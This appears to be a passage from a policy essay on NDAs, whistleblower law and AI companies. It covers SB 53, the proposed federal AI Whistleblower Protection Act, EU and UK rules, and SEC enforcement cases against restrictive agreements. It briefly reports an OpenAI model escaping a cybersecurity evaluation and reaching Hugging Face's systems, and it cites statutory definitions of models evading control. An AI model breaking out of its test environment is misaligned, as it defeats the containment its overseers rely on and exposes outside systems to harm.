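Congress set a stricter rule for federal agencies in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13), an agency may not use or enforce a nondisclosure agreement unless it contains a prescribed statement. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Whistleblowers*, the statement makes clear that the agreement does not override employees' rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use other whistleblower protections. The rule would cover a government scientist who tests AI models, but not the staff of the company that built them.

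The rule gives agencies a strong reason to comply, since they cannot enforce an agreement that lacks the statement. Yet at least two have often left it out. One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of American nuclear plants. Its inspector general reported in 2024 that the agency had not told employees hired before the 2012 law about their rights (Nuclear Regulatory Commission OIG, *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses*). The statement was also missing from a security form and from agreements with other federal agencies.

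The commission emailed all 1,379 affected employees on 20 December 2024, about twelve years after Congress passed the law. Staff asked for the security form to be corrected in November 2024, but the new form did not appear until the end of December 2025. The inspector general read and accepted the email, but this does not show how many employees read it or felt freer to report a problem.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, has a similar problem. The 2012 law doesn't formally cover the agency, but Congress applies most of the same requirements to it through annual spending laws. In 2026 the NSA's inspector general examined five nondisclosure agreements that the agency had written, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog*. Four did not mention whistleblower protections, and the fifth had some relevant language but not the required statement. The statement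 was also missing from five other documents that implied a duty of secrecy but weren't called nondisclosure agreements.

NSA staff also sign forms to get access to especially sensitive information. Individual offices write these forms from a shared template, which did not contain the statement. When investigators interviewed the agency's experts, two of them opened the forms they used and saw that the statement was missing. The NSA accepted the findings and planned to make its chief of staff responsible for compliance. Senator Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements in 2024, had requested the review.

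These findings show that a legal duty can go unmet for years even when there is an official text to copy, though they do not show that either agency was trying to silence anyone. Both agencies have inspectors general who can demand to see every form. A private AI company has no inspector general, so outsiders would probably learn about a missing notice only from a leak, a lawsuit or a government investigation.

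### California's letters about void noncompetes

California required employers to tell workers by 14 February 2024 that their noncompetes were void, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*. The requirement covered current employees and former employees who had worked for them after 1 January 2022. Employers had to send each person an individual written message, to both their last known postal address and their email address.

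An employer that ignored this duty committed an act of unfair competition. Amundsen Davis' *California's New Noncompete Notice Requirement*, a law firm's summary, puts the fine at up to $2,500. If a court treated each missing letter as a separate violation, a company that failed to write to 1,000 people could owe $2.5 million. Unlike the penalty for omitting the trade-secret notice, this fine does not depend on the employer suing anyone.

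Letters are well suited to noncompetes because one sentence is enough. A noncompete that is void in California is void whichever competitor the worker joins. A letter about an NDA has to explain which disclosures the law protects and to which recipients. Where the law is unsettled, an accurate letter would have to say that nobody knows whether a court would enforce the promise, which would do little to reassure an anxious employee.

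### SB 53's notice to AI staff

Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, has required developers of the most advanced models to give a notice about whistleblower rights, but only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities might see an alarming test result and not be entitled to the notice.

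A company can comply in two ways. It can display a notice in the workplace, as long as new recruits receive the same information and remote workers receive it periodically. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that they receive and acknowledge it. The second way is better for employees, because the company has to check that the notice reached them. But neither requires the company to write to people who have already left, some of whom may be bound by a separation agreement.

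SB 53's fines of up to $1 million cover failures such as not publishing safety documents or not reporting serious incidents, but not failing to give staff notice of their rights. An employee could go to court over a breach of the whistleblower provisions, but someone who never received the notice may not know that those provisions exist.

### Savings clauses, posters and letters

Companies often mention employees' rights in a savings clause, a sentence stating that the agreement does not restrict reports to the authorities. A savings clause is easy to add and can make an otherwise overbroad NDA lawful. But it helps only employees who find and understand it, and many won't. Few of the recruiters Cowgill and colleagues studied read page 7 of their contracts, where the noncompete was, and a savings clause there would probably get no more attention.

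Placing the notice of employees' rights on the first page should help. When the noncompete was on that page and needed its own signature, every recruiter spent at least six seconds there. A reader can notice a clause in that time but can hardly work out whether it covers a report about a dangerous model.

A poster stays in view after an employee has forgotten the contract. But it has to be general, so employees cannot tell from it what they have signed, and those who work from home may never see it. Since 2026, another California law has required employers to send every worker a yearly notice of their main labour rights. *New California law requires annual workplace rights notice* (California Labor Commissioner's Office, 2026) lists email, text message and delivery in person as acceptable methods. Employers must write the notice in a language normally used at the workplace.

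A personal letter can identify the agreement the employee signed and explain what it does not forbid. The employee can also keep the letter and show it to a lawyer. The letter's timing probably matters as much as its wording. The recruiters' noncompete had no detectable effect until the first firm reminded them of it, which suggests that employees most need to hear about their rights when an employer brings up their obligations, usually as they leave. By then, they may have forgotten an explanation they received on their first day.

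A badly written letter could even strengthen the deterrent. If an employee has forgotten about an NDA, a letter with three paragraphs on the duty of secrecy and one vague sentence on the exceptions would mostly remind them to keep quiet.

### What a signed release adds

An employer can also give up its claim in writing. Cowgill and colleagues tested this in the last part of their experiment, when the recruiters were three to four months into a six-month noncompete. The competing firm advertised another recruiting job through a separate account. The researchers randomly varied whether each recruiter heard about the job before or after the first firm released them from the noncompete.

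| Recruiters who had been told about the job | Share who applied |
|---|---|
| Had a noncompete, not yet released | 25% |
| Had a noncompete, released | 34% |
| Never had a noncompete | About 42% |

The release therefore closed about half of the gap between people with and without a noncompete. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences between people who agreed to a noncompete and those who never had one. Some recruiters may also have missed the message, or lost interest in the competitor after the earlier reminder.

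The message that released the recruiters from their noncompetes also reminded them that their confidentiality agreement still applied. Recruiters without a noncompete received the same reminder, and it had no detectable effect on whether they applied. An employer can probably release people from one promise, hold them to another, and still get most of the benefit, at least when the remaining promise does not restrict what they want to do. An employee who wants to publish a test result is in a different position, because the confidentiality agreement restricts publication.

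The experiment tested the effect of releasing workers from a noncompete, not the effect of telling them their rights. To compare the two, researchers would need another group who learned that their noncompete was void while the first firm did not rule out enforcing it. Comparing the groups would show how much workers gain from knowing the law and how much from the employer giving up its claim.

A release has a clear advantage over a notice when a term is valid or its validity is unsettled. A company can't truthfully tell an employee that a valid non-disparagement agreement is void, but it can end the agreement whether or not a court would have enforced it. OpenAI's 2024 memo released many former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. California's Civil Code makes a written release binding even if the employee gives nothing in return.

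### A weak notice and a strong one

Suppose an engineer is leaving an AI company in California, where the engineer's job was to assess serious risks from its models. A weak notice, deep in the separation agreement, might read:

> Nothing in this Agreement limits any rights Employee may have under applicable whistleblower laws. See the Company's Reporting Policy for details.

A strong notice would be a letter to the engineer, signed by someone with authority to bind the company:

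> You signed a confidentiality agreement when you joined us and a non-disparagement agreement in 2025. You may report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency and give it the documents it needs to understand your report. You may warn the California Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger from our models, even if we have broken no law. You may show your agreements and this letter to anyone. We permanently release you from the non-disparagement agreement, so you may also criticise us publicly without revealing confidential information. You do not need to ask us or tell us if you do any of these things, and we will not sue you, reduce your equity or exclude you from a share sale for doing them. In general, you must still keep our source code, model weights and unpublished test results from the press, the public and other companies. The law makes some exceptions,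 and others are unsettled. We will pay for three hours with a lawyer of your choice and will not ask what you discussed.

The weak notice is accurate, but the engineer would already need to know whistleblower law to learn anything from it. The word "may" leaves open whether the engineer has any rights. To read the policy, the engineer would have to find it, perhaps after losing access to the company's internal website.

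The strong notice describes what the engineer can do and who can receive a report. It also addresses fears that would remain even if the engineer knew the law. The company promises not to sue or use the engineer's equity as punishment, and it releases the engineer from the promise not to criticise. It also pays for a lawyer, which makes it cheaper to get advice on the unsettled cases that no letter can resolve.

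The letter also states what remains forbidden. This protects the company's secrets and makes the rest of the letter more believable, since an employee would have reason to distrust an employer that claimed to allow everything. But the letter would not let the engineer publish the test results, and it could not stop another AI company from refusing to hire a known critic.

The company would give up some control over its reputation by sending the strong notice, and none of the notice laws described here requires a notice that strong. The weak notice would satisfy the federal trade-secret statute, as long as the company had given the engineer a policy on reporting suspected violations.

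## Does voiding the terms by statute remove the deterrent?

Voiding a term by statute removes part of the deterrent, mainly for disclosures whose legal status was unsettled. It does less for disclosures the law already protected. Many Californians still obey noncompetes that their state voided long ago, so a statute that only voids more terms may change very few people's behavior.

### What a new statute can add

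The most direct benefit of a statute is that employees can be more certain whether the terms are enforceable. In the earlier illustration, an employee put the chance of a lawsuit at one in five, the cost of a defence at $300,000 and the possible loss at $2 million. Suppose this employee wants to tell California's Attorney General about a dangerous model whose release breaks no law. Without a statute, a careful lawyer might give the company a 50% chance of enforcing the NDA, so the expected cost would be 0.2 × ($300,000 + 50% × $2 million), or $260,000. A statute that clearly covers the report might cut the company's chance to 5% and the expected cost to $80,000.

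The same statute would barely help an employee who wants to report fraud to the SEC. A lawyer would already put the company's chance of winning at about 5%, so repeating the rule in a statute would leave the expected cost near $80,000.

A statute can also permit disclosures that a court would previously have punished, as California's Silenced No More Act did for many public statements about unlawful acts at work. It can also attract publicity, which seems to explain part of the rise in criticism after three states passed laws narrowing NDAs.

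Finally, a statute can give employers a reason to rewrite their contracts. This may matter most, because workers tend to follow the terms as written. Employers have little reason to remove a term that the law merely declares void, but they have more reason if the law forbids them to offer it.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, does both. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The whistleblower rules apply to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The rules cover dangers from any of these companies' general-purpose models, including smaller ones.

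An employee who reports a danger has protection under SB 53 only if the report meets all of these conditions:

- The employee's job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by losing control of a model.
- The report goes to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.
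- The employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

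These limits exclude many serious concerns. If a chatbot worsened the mental illness of 200 users in separate conversations, the definition would not cover it, because no single incident would have harmed more than 50 people. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so an engineer in California could not rely on it to report lawful military use of a model, the kind of work Sofia Liguori objected to at DeepMind.

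Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical model, which a user could trick into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks, is a harder case because the company might argue that the person directing the attack is providing human oversight. But in the example the company also misdescribed its test results to the public. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The engineer could therefore report a suspected breach of the law instead of having to prove a danger.

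SB 53 also protects employees outside the safety team, because it preserves every employee's right under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, to report a suspected breach of SB 53. When legislators impose new safety duties on AI companies, they widen whistleblower protection even if they do not mention contracts.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A company that leaves the old wording in a new NDA therefore risks breaking the law before anyone makes a report. It could argue that a contract with a savings clause does not "prevent" reports, and courts have not settled how clear such a clause must be.

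Employees can sue over a breach and recover their legal fees if they win. They can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must then consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

### Is SB 53 too narrow?

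Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour law site OnLabor, argues that SB 53 protects too few people. It is unclear which employees are "responsible" for the risk of critical safety incidents, and he quotes a critic who points out that contractors, consultants and outside auditors clearly fall outside the law. An engineer who trains models and sees an alarming test result might not be covered either. The statute was supposed to remove uncertainty about protection, but this engineer would still be unsure, because coverage depends on their job description.

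Gantt nonetheless values the ban on restrictive contracts, because without it companies could undo the other protections with a broad NDA. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and giving employees a secure channel for them. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously within the company and must update them monthly on the investigation.

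The law's defenders can point out that the legislature wanted targeted rules that avoided burdening smaller companies, and that it acknowledged further laws might be needed. Narrow drafting may also have helped the bill pass. A California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it and three other business groups wanted amendments. These positions concerned the whole bill, so they don't show what companies thought of the whistleblower rules.

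The defenders' best reply is that employees outside the safety team can still use section 1102.5. That section helps employees who report lawbreaking, but it does little for those who report dangers that break no law, which were the main original gap in protection.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect more people and more kinds of report. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer, not only the largest AI developers. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's inadequate response to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to national security or to the public's health or safety. The report could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member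 of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so judges have decades of rulings to consult. The standard sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An employee who had foreseen the break-in might have struggled to show the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that SB 53 requires, but could more easily have described a substantial and specific danger. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers this protection for warnings about dangers that break no law the bill's most important feature.

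The bill's supporters have found problems in its wording. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. The phrase would require an employee to address both the danger and the company's response to it, and the company could cite almost any safeguard as an appropriate response, including, in Bullock and Arnold's example, the weak ones it had added. The objection is sound, but the bill reduces the problem by protecting anyone who "reasonably believes" that the response was inadequate, even if a court later disagrees.

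They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators. A researcher at a testing organisation may study an unreleased model under an unpaid partnership with its developer. The bill defines an "employer" as someone who pays the individual for work, so the developer would not count as this researcher's employer. Gitau and colleagues cite a similar gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later amended the act to cover subsidiaries.

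### What the no-waiver clause would do

Under the bill, no contract or condition of employment may waive or alter the rights the bill creates, and no agreement may force a whistleblower into arbitration first. The clause doesn't mention NDAs, but Gitau and colleagues read it as stopping a company from enforcing one against a protected report.

Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps only people who have already spoken, and does "nothing for the researcher still deciding whether to make the call". That is too strong, because a researcher who knows that the company would lose, and that a judge rather than an arbitrator would hear a retaliation claim, has less to fear from reporting. But the objection holds for a researcher who has never heard of the law and has only the contract to go by, since the bill would not require the company to change that contract. Sayidali and colleagues propose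 adding a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the SEC's rule.

The bill would not clearly protect equity either. It provides double back pay and compensation for other losses, but a court would have to decide whether these cover shares that a private company has cancelled or refused to let the employee sell. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence naming such penalties as unlawful retaliation would fix this. That sentence could help an employee whose wealth is in unsold shares more than the no-waiver clause would.

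### Where the federal proposals stand

The Senate referred the bill to a committee on 15 May 2025, and it had not moved since, according to the June 2026 update of Legisletter's tracker page, *S. 1792*. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in its favour.

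In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but senators submitted 90 other amendments to the same bill on 24 June alone (Congressional Record, 2026).

A third proposal, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), is a discussion draft from June that covers AI policy much more broadly. Sayidali and colleagues report that it contains whistleblower protections, including limits on NDAs. But Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a draft, evidently the same one, that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, including California's and New York's frontier safety laws.

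Such a suspension could reduce protection in California even if the federal rules were generous. Section 1102.5 would survive because it is a general employment law, but with fewer state safety duties in force, employees would have fewer violations to report. Whether SB 53's own whistleblower rules would survive depends on whether a court treated them as regulating AI development or employment.

All three federal measures were still proposals on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues published their analysis. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December. Any bill it has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

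### New York, the European Union and the United Kingdom

New York already protects workers who warn about dangerous activity that breaks no law. Section 740 of its Labor Law, in its present form since 2022, covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report the activity to a supervisor or a public body, though they must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body. The section forbids retaliation but does not void any contract term. An employee sued under an NDA would therefore have to persuade a judge that enforcing the NDA would be retaliation or would violate public policy.

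Under the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, no agreement can waive or limit a whistleblower's rights. A person who makes a protected report does not violate a duty of secrecy, provided they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. It covers contractors, former staff, shareholders and unpaid volunteers.

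The directive protects employees who report breaches, but not those who report a danger that involves no breach. But a "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that ignores a dangerous test result may therefore be breaking the law. Employees can go to the press if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. An engineer in Paris could use these rules against an American company, but a court in California would not be bound to apply them to an engineer in San Francisco. The rules also do not protect DeepMind's staff in London, because Britain has left the EU.

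British workers instead have section 43J, which voids terms that would block a protected disclosure. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will also void terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, including non-disparagement clauses, according to *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, a guide from the trade union law firm Thompsons. "Excepted agreements" will remain valid, presumably so that a victim who wants privacy can still agree to it. The government consulted on the conditions for these agreements earlier in 2026.

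In November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that the harassment rule would start in January 2027 (*Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight*, 2026). Lawyers at Crossland Solicitors had expected it to start in September (*Employment Rights Act 2025*). The government plans further steps for freelancers. None of this covers a warning about an AI model unless the warning also concerns harassment or a crime against the person speaking.

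| Law | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Allows disclosure to the press? | Reaches contracts signed earlier? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, if catastrophic and reported by a covered employee | No | Yes, the company cannot enforce them | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Yes, if substantial and specific | No | Probably, but the bill does not say so | Proposed as of August 2026 |
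| Labor Law section 740 (New York) | Yes, if substantial and specific | No | Has no rule on contracts | In force |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Only if it defeats the purpose of the rules | Yes, on conditions | Yes | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Section 43J (UK) | Yes, if it threatens health or safety | Yes, on strict conditions | Yes | In force |
| Harassment rule (UK) | No | Yes, about harassment or discrimination | No | Due in January 2027 |

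### Should a new law reach old contracts?

A law that covers only new contracts leaves out most of the people who now have something to report. Many AI researchers signed their agreements years ago. The British harassment rule has this weakness, since under the November announcement it would void clauses only in "all new NDAs" between workers and employers. Sarah Wynn-Williams, whose agreement with Meta dates from 2017, responded, "Make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak," according to Bot Mutiny.

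The objection is that the employer may have paid for the promise, as Meta says it paid Wynn-Williams. If Parliament or Congress cancelled her promise, she would keep the money and Meta would lose part of what it had paid for. The US Constitution also restricts state laws that impair existing contracts, though courts usually allow such a law if it is a reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose.

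Legislators can avoid most of this difficulty by regulating only what companies do next. SB 53 bans companies from enforcing these terms as well as from signing new ones. A company can't use a 2023 NDA to block a report that a covered employee makes to the Attorney General in 2027, but the law doesn't reopen disputes that ended before it took effect. The company loses little of what it bargained for, since it could never count on a court to suppress a warning to the authorities about mass deaths.

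The federal bill is less clear about whether it applies to existing agreements. It covers former employees, which suggests that its sponsors meant to reach agreements those people had already signed. But American courts presume that a statute does not apply to the past unless Congress says so. After Congress banned certain arbitration clauses in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, trial judges disagreed about whether the ban reached older contracts. Congress could prevent the same dispute by adding a sentence to the AI bill that says whether it covers agreements already signed.

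### The case for keeping confidentiality

Voiding NDAs entirely could do harm. If a legislature declared every AI company's NDA void and an engineer sold a training method that had cost $100 million to develop, the company would have to rely on trade secret law alone. That law covers only information that is valuable because it is secret, and the company would have to prove that the method qualifies. Companies might respond by letting fewer employees see sensitive work, which would also leave fewer people able to notice a problem.

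Even people who distrust the companies have reason to care about their security, because someone who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's safeguards. The federal bill includes lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI among the dangers worth reporting. But describing such a lapse in public could make a theft easier.

The evidence for a warning can itself be dangerous. To prove that a model helps people make a biological weapon, an employee might have to reveal the questions that got past its safeguards and the answers it gave. A regulator needs those details, but if a newspaper published them, some readers might use them to make a weapon.

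Employees can also benefit from being paid not to criticise a company. A departing researcher might prefer an extra $50,000 to the right to criticise a former employer, especially if they have nothing critical to say. If the law voids the promise, the company may stop offering the money. But the recruiters who signed noncompetes got no extra pay for them, so workers may get little for promises in standard-form contracts. Senior staff who negotiate their own exits probably get more. The public is still not a party to these agreements, and may lose a warning worth far more than $50,000.

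### Narrower ways to void a term

Most of these objections concern disclosures to the public or to competitors, so legislators can address them by voiding NDAs only for reports to particular recipients, as SB 53 and the federal bill both do. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the Attorney General to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before sharing a report with another part of government. An engineer can therefore report a complete test result without making it public.

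The effect of a protected disclosure still depends on whether the recipient acts on it, and the insiders who answered AIWI's survey had little confidence in the government. If an official ignores the engineer's test result, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill allows the engineer to take it to a newspaper.

The amendment from Gitau and colleagues would let an employee go public as a last resort if earlier reports had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if other channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. Classified information would stay protected. This would help an engineer whose reports everyone had ignored, but it would bring back some uncertainty. An anxious employee may not know how long is "reasonable" or how soon is "imminent", and the company's lawyers could argue about both. A fixed period, such as 90 days without a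 substantive reply, would be easier to follow, although any fixed period will sometimes be too long.

Another design would void non-disparagement terms but keep confidentiality agreements. A departing researcher could then say, "I resigned because I don't trust how this company tests its models," but could not publish the test results, so trade secrets and dangerous details would stay private. The rule would also be easy to remember, because it would not depend on whom the researcher told or whether the company had broken a law. If it had been in force in 2024, OpenAI could not have asked Daniel Kokotajlo to choose between his equity and his freedom to criticise the company.

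Legislators would still have to decide whether to allow an exception for promises of silence that an employee negotiates individually and is paid for. This exception would let employees keep bargaining with their silence, but senior staff would be most able to use it, and they often know the most about a company's decisions. A narrower exception would let companies buy silence about personal disputes but not about the safety of their products.

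These two designs work well together because the non-disparagement rule would let an employee warn the public that something is wrong, and the rule on recipients would let them give the evidence to an authority that can check it. The public would still have to take the warning partly on trust until the authority reported its findings.

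## Does punishing employers for using the terms work better?

Punishing employers should work better than only voiding the terms, because an employer can then lose money over a term that no worker has challenged. There is little evidence that it has worked. The main American example is a rule the SEC began enforcing in 2015, and at least one large retailer was still using a forbidden term in 2024. But most of the fines were small, and the SEC has imposed very few since January 2025.

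### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011, under the whistleblower programme that Congress had created the year before. The official text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report.

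The SEC also treats asking someone to sign a restrictive contract as impeding reports. It doesn't have to find an employee who stayed silent or show that the company enforced the term. If the SEC needed such an employee to bring a case, it could almost never apply the rule, because people who stayed silent are hard to find.

The rule's phrase "no person" covers far more than listed companies. National Law Review's *Does SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend to Any Person* notes that the SEC has used the rule against an investment adviser registered only with a state. Littler's *New SEC 'Risk Alert' on Confidentiality Agreements* explains that private companies that issue stock or give their staff equity can also face SEC enforcement. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. OpenAI is still private,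 but it pays its staff partly in equity, so the whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about its agreements in 2024 had good reason to think the rule applied.

The rule's protection is also limited to contact with the SEC about securities law. It covers an engineer who reports that an AI company lied to investors about a safety test, but not one who wants to tell California's Attorney General about a danger the company described honestly.

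Companies nearly always settle these cases. They typically agree to stop breaking the rule and pay a fine, and some also agree to rewrite their contracts and contact people who signed the old ones. The SEC cannot give a dismissed whistleblower their job back, according to GAO.

### KBR's interview form

The first case, in April 2015, concerned KBR, an engineering and construction company. When KBR investigated possible wrongdoing, it had witnesses sign a statement promising not to discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" and accepting that they could lose their jobs if they did. WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* notes that KBR had used this wording since before the rule existed, and that the SEC knew of nobody the wording had stopped from reporting.

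KBR's form did not mention the SEC, and the company had an ordinary reason to use it, since witnesses who compare stories can spoil an investigation. But a witness who had just described a possible fraud would have needed permission from KBR's lawyers before telling the SEC about it.

Crowell & Moring's *SEC Claims Employer's Confidentiality Agreement Muzzles Whistleblowers* reports that KBR paid a $130,000 fine and added a sentence to its confidentiality agreement allowing employees to report possible violations of federal law to any government agency without the company's approval. KBR also agreed to try to notify past signers that they did not need permission. These notices may have helped more than the fine, because they were meant for people whom the old wording could still deter.

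### J.P. Morgan and the $18 million fine

The largest fine for impeding reports, $18 million, concerned customers, not employees. From March 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan's securities business regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidential release if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). The practice affected hundreds of clients.

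Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Broke Whistleblower Protection Rule, SEC Alleges* (2024) quotes from the release, in which clients promised not to sue the firm or encourage anyone else to do so. They also had to keep the settlement and the facts behind it confidential. They could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it first. This exception was almost useless, because the SEC would rarely know whom to question unless somebody came forward.

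J.P. Morgan had itself reported several of the disputes to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action Over Retail Client Agreements* (2024) explains that the SEC decided this did not make up for the wording. ThinkAdvisor's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18M Over Whistleblower Violations* (2024) reported that the firm accepted a formal censure as well as the fine, without admitting or denying the findings.

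### The enforcement record

The SEC brought nearly two dozen cases between 2015 and October 2023, according to Regulatory and Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023). GAO counted 32 by November 2024. The SEC brought the most cases, 11, in fiscal year 2024 and announced seven of them on a single day in September.

The SEC then announced no settlement of this kind between January 2025 and May 2026, when it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) notes that this was the first under the current chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers tips and rewards but mentions no cases about impeding reports. Enforcement also fell overall. The agency's 456 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025 were the fewest in at least two decades, according to Sidley's *SEC Enforcement FY2025 Results Signal Shift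 in Priorities* (2026).

| Company | Year of fine | Who signed | Main problem | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | Witnesses in internal investigations | Needed the company's permission to talk | $130,000 |
| BlackRock | 2017 | Departing employees | Gave up SEC rewards | $340,000 |
| D. E. Shaw | 2023 | Current and departing employees | No exception for the SEC; leavers had to state that they had filed no complaints | $10 million |
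| J.P. Morgan | 2024 | Retail clients | Could not contact the SEC first | $18 million |
| Foot Locker | 2026 | Departing employees | Gave up SEC rewards | $148,000 |

An agreement can break the rule even if it allows reporting. Foot Locker's separation agreements expressly allowed people to file a charge with the SEC or take part in an investigation, but required them to give up any reward in return for severance pay. About 148 people signed between July 2020 and June 2024. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the agency acknowledged that it knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the term. It still found a breach, since a reward is one of the few things that can offset the personal harm of reporting. OpenAI's whistleblowers also complained that its agreements made people give up rewards.

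The fine came to $1,000 per agreement. The order did not require Foot Locker to write to the people who had signed, so some of them may still think they cannot collect a reward.

### Did the fines change what companies wrote?

The early fines seem to have changed little. SEC officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023 that the 2016 and 2017 cases had not reduced the number of offending contracts, according to Schweller (2023), in *Recent SEC Enforcement Put Pressure on Companies to Not Stifle Whistleblowing*. The officials were conceding this about their own agency's cases, but they were also explaining why it needed to bring more. NYU's *SEC Reboots Employment Agreements via Whistleblower Protections*, an early commentary, had predicted that the fines "would hardly scare a large corporation" and said they were probably lower than the companies' legal bills.

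The $10 million fine against the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw in September 2023 got more attention. Lawyers told the *Journal* that the fine had startled some companies into rereading their contracts. Foot Locker began removing its own term in March 2024, two months after J.P. Morgan's fine and before the SEC contacted Foot Locker. The timing fits the idea that large fines work, but the SEC's order does not give Foot Locker's reason.

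D. E. Shaw's history suggests that companies may fix only part of the problem. The firm revised its policies and employment agreement in 2017 and 2018 to allow reports to the government, but left the release for departing employees unchanged until June 2023, according to Littler's *SEC Continues Attack on Non-Disclosure Agreements and Personnel Policy Provisions*. They had to sign it to receive deferred pay, which in some cases came to millions of dollars. The SEC found that the agreements had discouraged at least one former employee from contacting the agency, which makes this one of the few cases with a known victim.

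The number of cases is not enough to tell whether punishing employers works, because it depends on how hard the SEC looks for violations. Eleven cases in one year could mean that many companies were still breaking the rule or that the agency had started searching for them. Offending terms still turned up in 2024, so nine years of enforcement had not eliminated them, but this doesn't show whether they had become rarer.

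The number of tips is also a poor measure. The SEC received 4,218 in fiscal year 2016, according to Business Law Today's *Don't Blow It*, and about 27,000 in fiscal year 2025. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of the later tips, but the total more than tripled even without those. But the SEC also paid large, well-publicised rewards during this period, which probably attracted many tips, and many tips come from investors who never signed anything.

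A study described by Chicago Booth found that the SEC's whistleblower programme reduced the probability of accounting fraud at a company by roughly 7%. The programme combines rewards, protection from retaliation and the ban on impeding reports, so the study cannot isolate the ban's effect.

Listed companies often have to publish their senior executives' separation agreements, so a researcher could test the effect of penalties directly. The study would count how many of these agreements allowed reports to the SEC before and after the KBR case, and again after the large fines of 2023 and 2024. No such study appears to have been published.

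### Fines for void noncompetes

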